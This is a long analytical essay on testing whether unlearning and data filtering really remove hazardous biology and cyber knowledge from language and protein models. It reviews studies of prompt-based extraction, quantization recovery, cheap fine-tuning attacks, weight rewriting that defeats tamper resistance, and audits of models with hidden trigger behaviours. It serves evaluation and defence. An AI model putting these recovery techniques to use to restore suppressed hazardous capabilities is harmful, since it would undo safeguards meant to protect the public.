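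The last possibility is the easiest to check. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), some unlearning methods, when applied strongly enough, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score to between 23 and 25 percent. The same models scored between 20 and 29.5 percent on a broad test of general knowledge. Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests, so the loss was not specific to biology. A developer who reported only the biology score could present this general loss as a success.

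A problem with the answer format is harder to notice because the model may otherwise seem to work normally. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested for this problem in publicly available models that had unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material. The figures here come from a Chinese news article on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). With lettered options, some of the models scored close to 25 percent. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

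A model that ranks the right answer first may still be unable to write it out, and an attacker usually needs it written out. But recognition is useful to someone who can propose several candidates and ask the model to choose, as Proud and Fram did with their yes-or-no questions about geography. Shone and Dunlap also found more direct evidence that the knowledge had survived. In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behavior put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

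The methods that looked best on the test with lettered answers seemed to disrupt the model's later processing when it was given text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the model work out the answer partway through its layers but suppressed it near the output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that both kinds of method had mostly hidden the knowledge.

Fan and colleagues had models answer in their own words and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate how much an unlearning method removed. They also report that a multiple-choice test of general knowledge doesn't fully capture how much else NPO makes a model forget. A model may still be able to pick the right letter after it has lost the ability to explain anything. A developer who uses multiple choice for both the forget set and the retain set can therefore overestimate both how much hazardous knowledge was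 removed and how much other knowledge was kept.

### Rewording the question

A test can also fail because it uses only one way of asking. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a small Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, then tried four methods of removing two of those authors. The removal worked by the usual measure, Forget Quality, which compares the model's behavior on the forgotten material with that of a reference model that never saw it. One of the methods, a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1.

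The researchers then had a second AI model write prompts to elicit the biographies and rewrite the prompts that failed. It used eight approaches, such as claiming authority or asking the tested model to play a role. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed. Between 72.8 and 84.3 percent of responses leaked information, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest leak rate, at 45 to 70 percent, while prompts that claimed authority had a rate of 82.5 to 90 percent. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice prompts would have underestimated how much the models could still reveal.

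TOFU defines Forget Quality as the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a score of 0.999 means only that the test detected no difference. With 40 questions, the test had little power to detect one.

The leak rates also have weaknesses. The judge counted a response as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real one. Some correct answers may also be guesses. The paper's main example is a prompt that gets the unlearned model to name the birthplace of an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The answer is Kuwait City, which a model that had never read the biography might well have guessed from the name. Determining how much of the 73 to 84 percent is surviving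 knowledge would require measuring such a model's leak rate under the same prompts.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and 2.95 percent of the responses leaked. This test used a different measure, which counted the words that a response shared with the reference answer. The leak rate was 10 percent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answer was in English, few words would match however much the models knew. Running the original model, which knew the biographies, on the same translated questions would show whether the test works in those languages.

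### Compressing the model after the test

In Wang and Deng's experiment with news articles, rounding a model's parameters to four bits restored much of the unlearned material. Sadhu and colleagues looked for the same effect in hazardous knowledge by applying six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measuring its score on the WMDP biology questions before and after compression.

Where a method had clearly lowered the score, compression raised it again. The paper gives the rise as up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. This effect is much smaller than the one in news articles, or than the 83 percent recovery that the researchers cite from a 2025 study. Still, after allowing for guesses, a rise of 6 points means the model can again answer about 8 percent of the questions, or roughly 100 of them, without anyone having attacked it.

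Some methods seemed to survive compression mostly because they had changed so little. In a wider set of 94 experiments, preference methods such as NPO and methods designed to protect the retain set lowered the hazardous score by an average of 1.6 points. A regulator who checked only whether the score stayed the same after compression would favor these methods.

Sadhu's team also attributes the problem to edits too small to survive rounding, which it measured at 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between four-bit values. The team's method concentrates its edits in about 3 percent of the parameters and makes each edit large enough to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the biology score by a further 4 points, so the problem is avoidable, at least for this type of compression.

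### When a damaged model looks secure

Evaluators who distrust a low score often retrain the model briefly on some of the material it was meant to forget. If the score then rises sharply, the knowledge was probably still in the model. A score that stays low may mean the removal is durable, but Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that it can also stay low because the model is broken.

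The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the resulting models on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, on neighboring subjects that a model should keep (virology, college biology and computer security), and on the rest of a general test. They then retrained 11 of the 12 models with the same budget. The drops below are shares of the original score, and the recovery is in percentage points.

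| Method | Drop on WMDP | Drop on neighboring subjects | Points regained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.1 percent | 1.6 percent | less than 1 |
| RMU | 48.4 percent | 27.9 percent | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9 percent | 49.2 percent | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 percent | 57.4 percent | 1.2 at most |
| Gradient difference | 55.1 percent | 59.0 percent | 1.2 at most |

Gradient ascent looks far more secure than RMU in the last column, but only because it had wrecked the model. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts what it reads, was about a thousand times higher than before. The retraining budget was enough for the RMU model to regain roughly everything it had lost, but not enough to repair a model that could no longer handle ordinary language. ATU also regained almost nothing, but that was because it had barely changed the model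 and so had almost nothing to regain.

TRIAGE adds a measurement of the model's parameters that helps to separate these cases. For a collection of texts C, it estimates how sensitive the model's loss L is to each parameter θ_i:

F_i(C) = average over x in C of (∂L(x) / ∂θ_i)²

It then compares the whole list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift(C) = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

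On Wikipedia text, the shift was between 11 and 22 percent for the four methods that had badly damaged the model, and at most 2.2 percent for the other eight. Models treated with those four methods also scored poorly on general tests. A regulator could therefore catch this failure without the new measure by requiring a minimum level of general ability before counting any result about resistance.

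The two approaches give different results on neighboring subjects. A method called DPO changed the sensitivities for neighboring text by 17.8 percent, more than twice as much as for the hazardous text, yet accuracy on those subjects fell by only 6.6 percent. Either the internal change is harmless or the questions missed some damage, and Ataee and Triantafillou can't tell which. They say a large shift does not prove removal, and suggest using it to pick out models that need further testing.

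### When the user supplies the missing facts

Some critics think that even a perfect closed-book test would measure the wrong thing, because language models can use information in a prompt that they never saw in training. If someone pastes in a paper on the missing subject, a model with good general scientific ability can explain the paper, apply it and correct mistakes. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues called this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024), and argued that developers who want to stop a model from producing certain content must also filter its inputs and outputs. O'Brien's filtered models could also use information supplied in the prompt.

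A correct response doesn't show whether unlearning worked if the prompt contains the answer. But if the prompt contains only related facts and the model adds the missing one, the model retained that fact after unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) used the second kind of prompt on models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, placing two other true question-and-answer pairs about the same author before the question. It also tested a conversation in which the user deliberately reintroduces forgotten material, and a single such exchange fully reversed SimNPO's unlearning. For this second test, an evaluator would want to know how close the reintroduced material came to the answer.

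Defenders of removal reply that looking things up takes effort, and that the people regulators worry about most may be bad at it. An attacker has to notice that something is missing, find a source, and judge whether the source is right. A novice who gets a confident but wrong instruction for one step out of ten may never learn which step failed. Some practical know-how also isn't written down in any one place, so an attacker has no single document to paste into the prompt.

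I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, but search tools weaken it.

A model connected to the internet can search for a missing fact itself, so the attacker doesn't have to find it. A company can block such searches on a model it hosts, but not on an open-weight model. Removing knowledge therefore protects best where the public literature is thin or scattered.

The argument rules out the claim that an unlearned model cannot help an attacker, but not the claim that it helps less. Evaluators can measure how much less by testing the unlearned model alone, with relevant documents in the prompt, and with a search tool. If the unlearned model with documents does as well as the original did without them, unlearning has only added the work of finding those documents. Evaluators could time volunteers of a stated skill level to learn whether that work takes ten minutes or several weeks.

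### How to validate a test of removal

By GAO's reasoning, a regulator should ask how often a test finds hazardous knowledge in models that are known to have it. Evaluators should start with the base model and test it in every format, language and compressed version that they use for the unlearned model. If the base model also fails the Arabic questions, the unlearned model's low score in Arabic is not evidence of removal.

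The base model is too easy a case, however, because nothing blocks its knowledge. For a harder case, evaluators could teach a model invented facts like TOFU's, block them in a way they know how to reverse, and check whether the test still finds them. Removing the block afterward would confirm that the facts had been there throughout. Using invented facts also avoids creating a new dangerous model.

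Shone and Dunlap ran a similar test for hidden habits. As 凤凰网 describes it, they gave an AI auditor 68 modified models, 58 with a concealed behavior and 10 without, and didn't tell it which were which. The auditor identified the behavior in 40 percent of its attempts when it had access only to the models' outputs. A tool that pushed each model further in the direction of its recent training raised this to 61 percent, and neuron readings raised it to 75 percent. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and no audit prompt mentioned that year. The same AI model served as auditor and, with the answer key, as judge, and finding a habit is a different task from finding hazardous knowledge. But the experiment measured how much an audit misses when it relies on outputs alone.

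A regulator can correct a test's detection limit by using the share of knowledge that the test detects in blocked models. Suppose validation shows that this share is only 40 percent. The biology questions could at best detect a model that knew 5 percent of the answers, so the real limit is 5 / 0.4, or about 13 percent. A finding of no hazardous knowledge would then mean that the model probably knows less than 13 percent of the answers to the questions asked.

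Evaluators also need models that never had the knowledge, to measure how often the test gives a false positive. Testing such models would have shown, for instance, how many of Gupta's leaks were lucky guesses. The set should also include some badly damaged models, which should be classified as damaged rather than clean.

Validation carries over less easily between models than between buildings. A swab that detects spores on one steel surface will probably work on a similar one, since the spores are the same, but unlearning methods behave less consistently. In the TRIAGE experiments, RMU left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged, affected the hazardous subjects most in the Llama models, and affected neighboring subjects at least as much as the hazardous ones in Zephyr-7B. A test that reliably exposes RMU in one model family may therefore miss it in another, and it may miss a new method entirely. Developers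 can also tune a method, even unintentionally, until it passes a test they use every day. A regulator would have to revalidate the test for each new model family and type of method, and keep some of its questions and formats secret from developers.

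## How cheaply removed knowledge can be retrained

Crews often clean polluted groundwater by pumping it out and treating it while fresh water flows in. Clay and soil particles release the contaminant more slowly than the pumps replace the water, so samples can look clean while the pumps run even if the ground still holds plenty of it. After the pumps stop, the concentration can rise again, which engineers call rebound. EPA therefore has operators stop pumping and let the groundwater settle before they test whether the site meets its standard.

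A benchmark score taken straight after unlearning doesn't show whether the knowledge would return with further training. To check, an evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model and tests it again, which takes hours.

Fine-tuning a model after unlearning may add knowledge it never had. A higher score afterward can therefore mean either that the model still had the hazardous knowledge or that it learned it from the new data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) addresses this problem. The ambiguity mostly disappears when the fine-tuning data contain nothing hazardous.

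### What a few steps of training bring back

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, started with an RMU model that scored 29.9 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Its base model had scored 64.4 percent. They fine-tuned the RMU model on five examples unrelated to the hazardous material, and its score rose to 62.4 percent. The share of the lost score that came back is

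(62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 32.5 / 34.5 ≈ 94 percent

The rise of 32.5 points means the model answered about 410 more of the test's 1,273 questions correctly. Five unrelated examples can't teach a model that many answers, so it must have had the knowledge all along.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an unlearned model on public medical articles, which were harmless and loosely related to the forgotten subject, and the model again gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons. O'Brien and colleagues, who compiled the sizes of earlier attacks, list this work as using at most 15 examples and 8 training steps. A hospital that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore undo the removal without anyone noticing.

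Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They also compared attacks that change a model's internals with attacks that only use prompts. Models that were vulnerable to changes in their weights also tended to be vulnerable to prompts the evaluators hadn't tried, and the weight changes usually recovered at least as much. A relearning test is therefore useful even for a model that never leaves a company's servers, because it gives a rough upper bound on what an unknown jailbreak could extract. This bound was observed in the models they tested, and nobody has proved that it holds for others.

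Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also restore removed knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned unlearned models on only the retain set, which is harmless data. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 44.6 to 27.0 percent, and this fine-tuning raised it back to 42.4 percent.

They give a reason why some edits survive such training. In one layer of a network, the update to the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, is proportional to the activation x_j of that input:

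∂L/∂W_ij = x_j · (∂L/∂s_i)

Here s_i is the output of the layer and L is the loss. If input j is active only on forgotten content, x_j is close to zero on ordinary text, so training on ordinary text barely changes the weight. Chen and colleagues therefore set to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, their pruned model scored 34.4 percent and rose only to 37.6 percent after the harmless training. Before that training, though, it had kept more hazardous knowledge than the RMU model, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge had dropped from 58.6 to 53.3 percent. The protection also weakens when the attacker has some of the forgotten material, because that material activates the inputs again.

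### How a weak attack produces a false pass

A relearning test can fail to find rebound because the evaluator trained the model badly. For example, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, may be so low that the model barely changes or so high that training wrecks it.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked ten earlier defenses at a range of learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They counted the steps each model took to pass 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions, and stopped after about 510 steps if it hadn't. The table gives some of their results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B. TAR is designed to resist tampering, and the flattened version of NPO follows Fan and Jia in looking for parameters where the forget loss is flat.

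| Model | Score before the attack | Score at the end, lowest rate | Steps to pass 60 percent, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9 percent | 55.8 percent | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 percent | 50.6 percent | 46 |
| NPO, flattened | 27.5 percent | 45.6 percent | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0 percent | 30.7 percent | 66 |
| Never unlearned | 48.2 percent | over 60 percent, after 93 steps | 10 |

All ten defenses failed at the highest learning rate. TAR failed in about 66 steps at a higher learning rate, but at the lowest rate, 510 steps of training raised its score by less than two points. A regulator who saw only the lowest-rate result would have concluded that TAR was almost immune to retraining.

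The 60 percent threshold is well above the ordinary model's starting score of 48.2 percent, so some of the increase must come from something other than restored knowledge, such as practice with the format or new facts. The most informative comparison is with the bottom row, which shows the model that had never unlearned anything. At the highest rate, the same attack needed only about 13 more steps on the RMU model.

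Rosati and colleagues' own defense did hold at every rate, in that fine-tuning ruined the model before it could learn. The defense greatly enlarges a few of the scaling factors in the model's layers, which makes further training unstable. But it protects mainly against attackers who don't know how it works. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who does know can add layers until the model is k times larger, which reduces the largest of these factors to its k-th root. Doubling the model's size, for example, would cut a factor of 10,000 to 100.

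Chen's experiments on TOFU, the test with invented authors, show that many other poorly chosen settings can keep retraining from recovering forgotten material. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can produce the rest of a forgotten answer from its first few words. Doubling the learning rate raised an RMU model's extraction strength from 0.047 to 0.461. A rate ten times higher gave only 0.134, because the training had damaged the model's general ability. The experiments also compared five optimizers, the rules for turning errors into changes to the parameters. At the learning rate used for this comparison, one optimizer restored most of the forgotten material, while two restored almost nothing from any model. The choice of data made a similar difference. One pass over forgotten examples alone left the RMU model at about 0.04, but one pass over a mixture of forgotten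 and retained examples brought it to 0.461.

Chen and colleagues ignore any setting in which no unlearned model recovers meaningfully, since such a setting can't distinguish a strong defense from a weak one. Before a failed attack counts as evidence of removal, a regulator could similarly require evaluators to show that the same attack recovers the knowledge from a model known to merely block it, such as a plain RMU version of the same base model. The attacked model should also still work, because a broken model can look resistant, as Ataee and Triantafillou found with gradient ascent.

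This safeguard is still incomplete because an attack tuned to undo RMU may work poorly against another method. Evaluators therefore need to tune attacks separately for each model and report the most successful one, along with the number they tried.

### Models that never saw the material

Filtering the pretraining data should be harder to undo, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien's *Deep Ignorance* is the main test of this on language models. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch under a computing contract worth $476,000. Filtering increased the amount of computation by less than 1 percent.

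The filter began with a list of 6,178 scientific terms that another AI model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. A strong version dropped every document containing two or more of them, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier in the last stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent on the full WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues didn't rely on it. They used the 868 questions left after removing those that three other AI models could all answer without being shown the question. They also used 1,076 questions in a cloze format, in which the evaluator never shows the model the options together and compares the probability the model assigns to each one. Guessing gives about 25 percent on both sets.

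| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 percent | 36.3 percent | 56.1 percent |
| Strong filter | 35.4 percent | 24.4 percent | 55.5 percent |
| Weak filter | 34.0 percent | 26.8 percent | 57.9 percent |

They then attacked the models with two passes over 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics, about 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. WMDP's questions came from this same collection, so the attack trained the models on the test's source material. O'Brien's team reports that filtering held up more than ten times as well as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does.

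The team also trained the model on 80,000 of the filtered-out documents that its classifier scored as most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these restored less knowledge than the scientific papers did, especially on the cloze questions. An attacker's success therefore depends on the quality of the data as well as the amount.

### Whether 10,000 steps undid the filter

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, based on their reading that O'Brien's models take up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to recover the lost performance. O'Brien's paper doesn't support that reading. The longest attack in it lasted 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant throughout. The estimate is therefore the cost of running that attack. By their account, full recovery with the same data and settings would cost more,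 but how much more can't be determined from the experiment.

The price itself seems about right. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald's team takes this as the total for all four runs and allows ten processor-hours for the most demanding kind, or $50 at $5 an hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

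6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the efficiency that Maiwald's team assumes for its own experiments, a slightly older processor would need about ten hours for this.

Other researchers have raised the filtered models' scores much faster. In Rosati and Zeng's sweep of learning rates, the strongly filtered model began at 40.8 percent. At the highest rate it passed 60 percent in about 126 steps, but at the second-highest it reached only 47.6 percent after 510 steps. The single learning rate that O'Brien's team reports using for its fine-tuning attacks lies between these two.

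The two experiments aren't equivalent, however. The starting score of 40.8 percent is close to what O'Brien's team measured on the full test, which includes questions a model can answer by guessing from the options. Rosati's attack may have taught the model to guess this way, which would raise its score without giving it any dangerous knowledge. The result is a good reason to repeat O'Brien's attack at several learning rates, using the stricter questions.

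Rosati, Carbo and colleagues posed a more fundamental challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). Anyone with a model's weights can rewrite them in ways that leave every output the same but change how quickly the model learns. This takes no data and almost no computation. The researchers rewrote the weights of O'Brien's models this way, ran a short attack of 293 steps, and then measured accuracy on the WMDP biology material used for training and on material held back.

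| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-back material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 percent | 45.3 percent |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3 percent | 54.0 percent |

Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite direction increased the steps it needed to reach 60 percent on the training material from 125 to 225, while the filtered model as released needed 150. The researchers conclude that the resistance O'Brien found was an artifact of how the model's parameters happened to be written.

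The results don't fully support that conclusion. On the held-back material, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although the gap is uncertain with only three runs each. The main comparison also uses rewriting for only one of the two models. To test whether filtering helps, we would want to compare each model in its fastest form, over an attack as long as O'Brien's.

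The experiment makes it harder to treat slow relearning as proof that knowledge is absent, because a developer could slow relearning without removing anything. Fast relearning does not prove that knowledge is present either. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple mathematical model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in a single step. A regulator who cares about tamper resistance therefore has to measure it directly, even if the developer can prove that the training data contained no hazardous material.

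### What recovery costs in protein models

The clearest measurements of how much retraining restores removed knowledge come from Maiwald's study of protein models, whose team includes several AISI researchers. A protein model learns from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives from other organisms. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size.

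This definition of recovery is better than a fixed score because its target is how the model would have performed without the filter. Filtering hardly affected the models' ability to predict non-viral sequences. The table shows what it took to restore their ability to predict viral ones. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The prices for the smaller models were calculated using Maiwald and colleagues' conversion for the largest model, which assumes that an H100 processor costs $4 an hour.

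| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The compute figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. Assuming six operations per parameter per training token, training the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so undoing the filter's effect took at most 0.4 percent as much compute.

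Larger models cost more to restore partly because filtering had removed more of their knowledge, so they had more to relearn, even though they learned faster per step. Maiwald's team suggests that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which many small organizations could afford. But the team trained only one model of each kind, and an earlier study of GPT-2 models by Rathi and Radford found a different trend in the share of training needed for recovery, so any extrapolation to larger models is a rough guess.

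The average also hides large differences between viruses. About 77.5 percent of the largest model's measured loss on viral sequences came from one family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. The unfiltered model had performed best on this family, so it had the most performance to lose there. Leaving these viruses out of the fine-tuning data didn't make performance on the others any harder to restore.

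The cost of recovery also varied by virus group. For the model with 650 million parameters, restoring the group made up mainly of viruses that infect bacteria cost the $14 to $15 shown in the table. Restoring the pathogens of most concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, which cost roughly $4 to $6. The model had already recovered influenza A by the first test, after less than $2 of computing. A regulator who relied on the table's figure would overestimate the cost of restoring the most concerning groups.

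An attacker may make some progress even without the missing sequences. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

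These tests all measure general ability with viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk, so the $79 spent on removing a safeguard should not be read as the cost of obtaining a weapon.

### Why recovery cost should be a curve

Chen's team continued its attack on TOFU models for ten passes over the data and could eventually extract most of the material from every unlearned model. The table shows the extraction strength after each stage, including for a reference model never trained on the forgotten authors.

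| Passes | Reference model | RMU | NPO | Chen's pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

RMU looks best before the attack and worst after one pass. If a regulator set a limit of 0.15 and tested after one pass, NPO and pruning would both meet it, but neither would after three passes. A single result therefore depends heavily on how many passes the evaluator runs. These results come from invented biographies in a model with one billion parameters. The number of passes would differ for hazardous knowledge in a large model, but the same problem would arise.

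The evaluator can avoid it by reporting the cost of reaching each level of performance. Let c_a(s) be the cost at which attack a first brings the model up to score s. The recovery cost is the cheapest among the attacks tried:

C(s) = min over a of c_a(s)

Plotting C(s) against s gives a curve. Rosati and colleagues define resistance similarly, as the number of steps until the model's loss falls to a chosen threshold. *DETER* measures the compute needed to reach a set loss on the forbidden subject.

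Evaluators can't try every attack, and someone may later find a cheaper one, so the curve they measure is an upper limit on the true cost. If an attack fails on a $50 budget, that proves only that this particular attack needs more than $50. Developers who report that their model "withstood" an attack should give the budget, and a regulator shouldn't assume that the model would withstand an attack with ten times as much.

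To turn the curve into a decision, the regulator needs a permitted score s*, a budget B for the attackers it has in mind, and a safety margin m. The model passes if

C(s*) ≥ m × B

Suppose B is $1,000, and m is 10 to allow for cheaper attacks that nobody has found yet. Reaching s* would then have to cost at least $10,000 for a model to pass. If s* were the performance of the unfiltered model, Maiwald's largest protein model would fail by a factor of more than 100. O'Brien's attack stopped at about $50, which is too little to show whether the filtered language models would pass.

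One curve is rarely enough, because some abilities take less retraining to recover than others. In the largest protein model, the ability to predict the effects of mutations returned after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of retraining (about $16 to $23), well before the ability to predict sequences did. Evaluators should draw separate curves for the subjects and tasks that matter, and apply the rule to the lowest curve.

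Evaluators should also put the reference model through the same attack. In Chen's experiment, the reference model's score rose from 0.060 to 0.365 after ten passes, which must be new learning because the model had nothing to recover. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison, fine-tuning each unlearned TOFU model on a tenth of the forget set and plotting the result beside that of a model trained only on the retain set. The retain-only model stayed low and one version of NPO stayed close to it, while a standard RMU model rebounded sharply. When an unlearned model's curve follows the reference model's, its earlier knowledge gives an attacker little advantage.

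### Whether data and skill are the real barrier

Prices such as $50 or $79 cover only computing. O'Brien's team argues that computing was never likely to stop anyone, because a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run thousands more for very little extra money. That person may lack suitable data, however. The team notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggests that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitute. If O'Brien's team is right, a recovery cost based on processor-hours could be too low by a factor of several hundred.

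This objection is weak for most unlearning methods, because an attacker doesn't have to find the knowledge elsewhere if it is still in the model. To recover it, Łucki's team needed five unrelated examples, and Chen's team used a retain set of ordinary text.

The objection is much stronger for filtering, but its strength depends on the subject. Most of the sequences that Maiwald's team used are public, so its estimate excludes the cost of finding them. The papers in WMDP's biology set came from PubMed, a public database, and part of the $200,000 paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. An attacker with cheap computing can also make do with a larger, less carefully chosen collection. The documents that O'Brien's team filtered out worked less well than the expert selection, but the team expects the gap to narrow if an attacker has all the removed documents.

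Skill is also a barrier. Maiwald's team says that some people who might want to reverse a filter may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model. But once one person publishes the restored weights of an open model, everyone else can download them, and the original cost of the data is no longer a barrier.

Where the important data are secret or scattered, controlling them may be a better safeguard than filtering alone. In a protein model with 650 million parameters, filtering out some viral families mostly affected performance on those families, and training on others did little to make up for the missing data. This suggests that an attacker who couldn't obtain sequences from a particular family would struggle to fully restore the model's ability with it. O'Brien's team cautions that the relationship between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and how well it works is poorly understood.

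A developer should report two estimates of the effort needed to recover the removed knowledge, one for an attacker who already has a good dataset and one for an attacker who has to build it. If the data are public, the regulator should use the lower estimate. If the developer relies on the higher estimate, it could support that figure by paying an outside team to build a harmless equivalent of the dataset from open sources, and recording how long the work took and how well the resulting attack performed.

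## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A retraining test can teach a model the answers, so a model can fail even if unlearning had removed the hazardous knowledge. Whether retraining revives old knowledge or teaches it afresh therefore matters to a developer who claims to have removed it, though not to someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

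Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They define removal using questions that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer and U(θ) stands for the parameters after unlearning, removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, apart from chance variation, the unlearned parameters would be the same if the founding year had been 1949.

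Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test estimates it. The evaluator collects independent facts that unlearning should have removed and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The evaluator then retrains the model on T and tests it on V. The facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, so a model that now answers questions about V correctly must have had that knowledge already. Unlearning tends to block a whole subject at once, so retraining that lifts the block for T tends to lift it for V too.

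Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events and their years, a general knowledge exam, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

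The rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three sets, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, but the share can be lower than 88 percent because lucky guesses count in both accuracies. If the original model scored 70 percent, for example, a rate of 88 percent would be a score of 61.6. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing earns from both scores leaves 36.6 points out of 45, or 81 percent.

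Results differed for a fourth set of facts, the random birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse, and they warn that tests built on it can make unlearning look better than it is. The warning applies to TOFU, since models also learn about its invented authors by fine-tuning.

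They also checked that their test could detect facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, although the facts still had to be in the untouched first half, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

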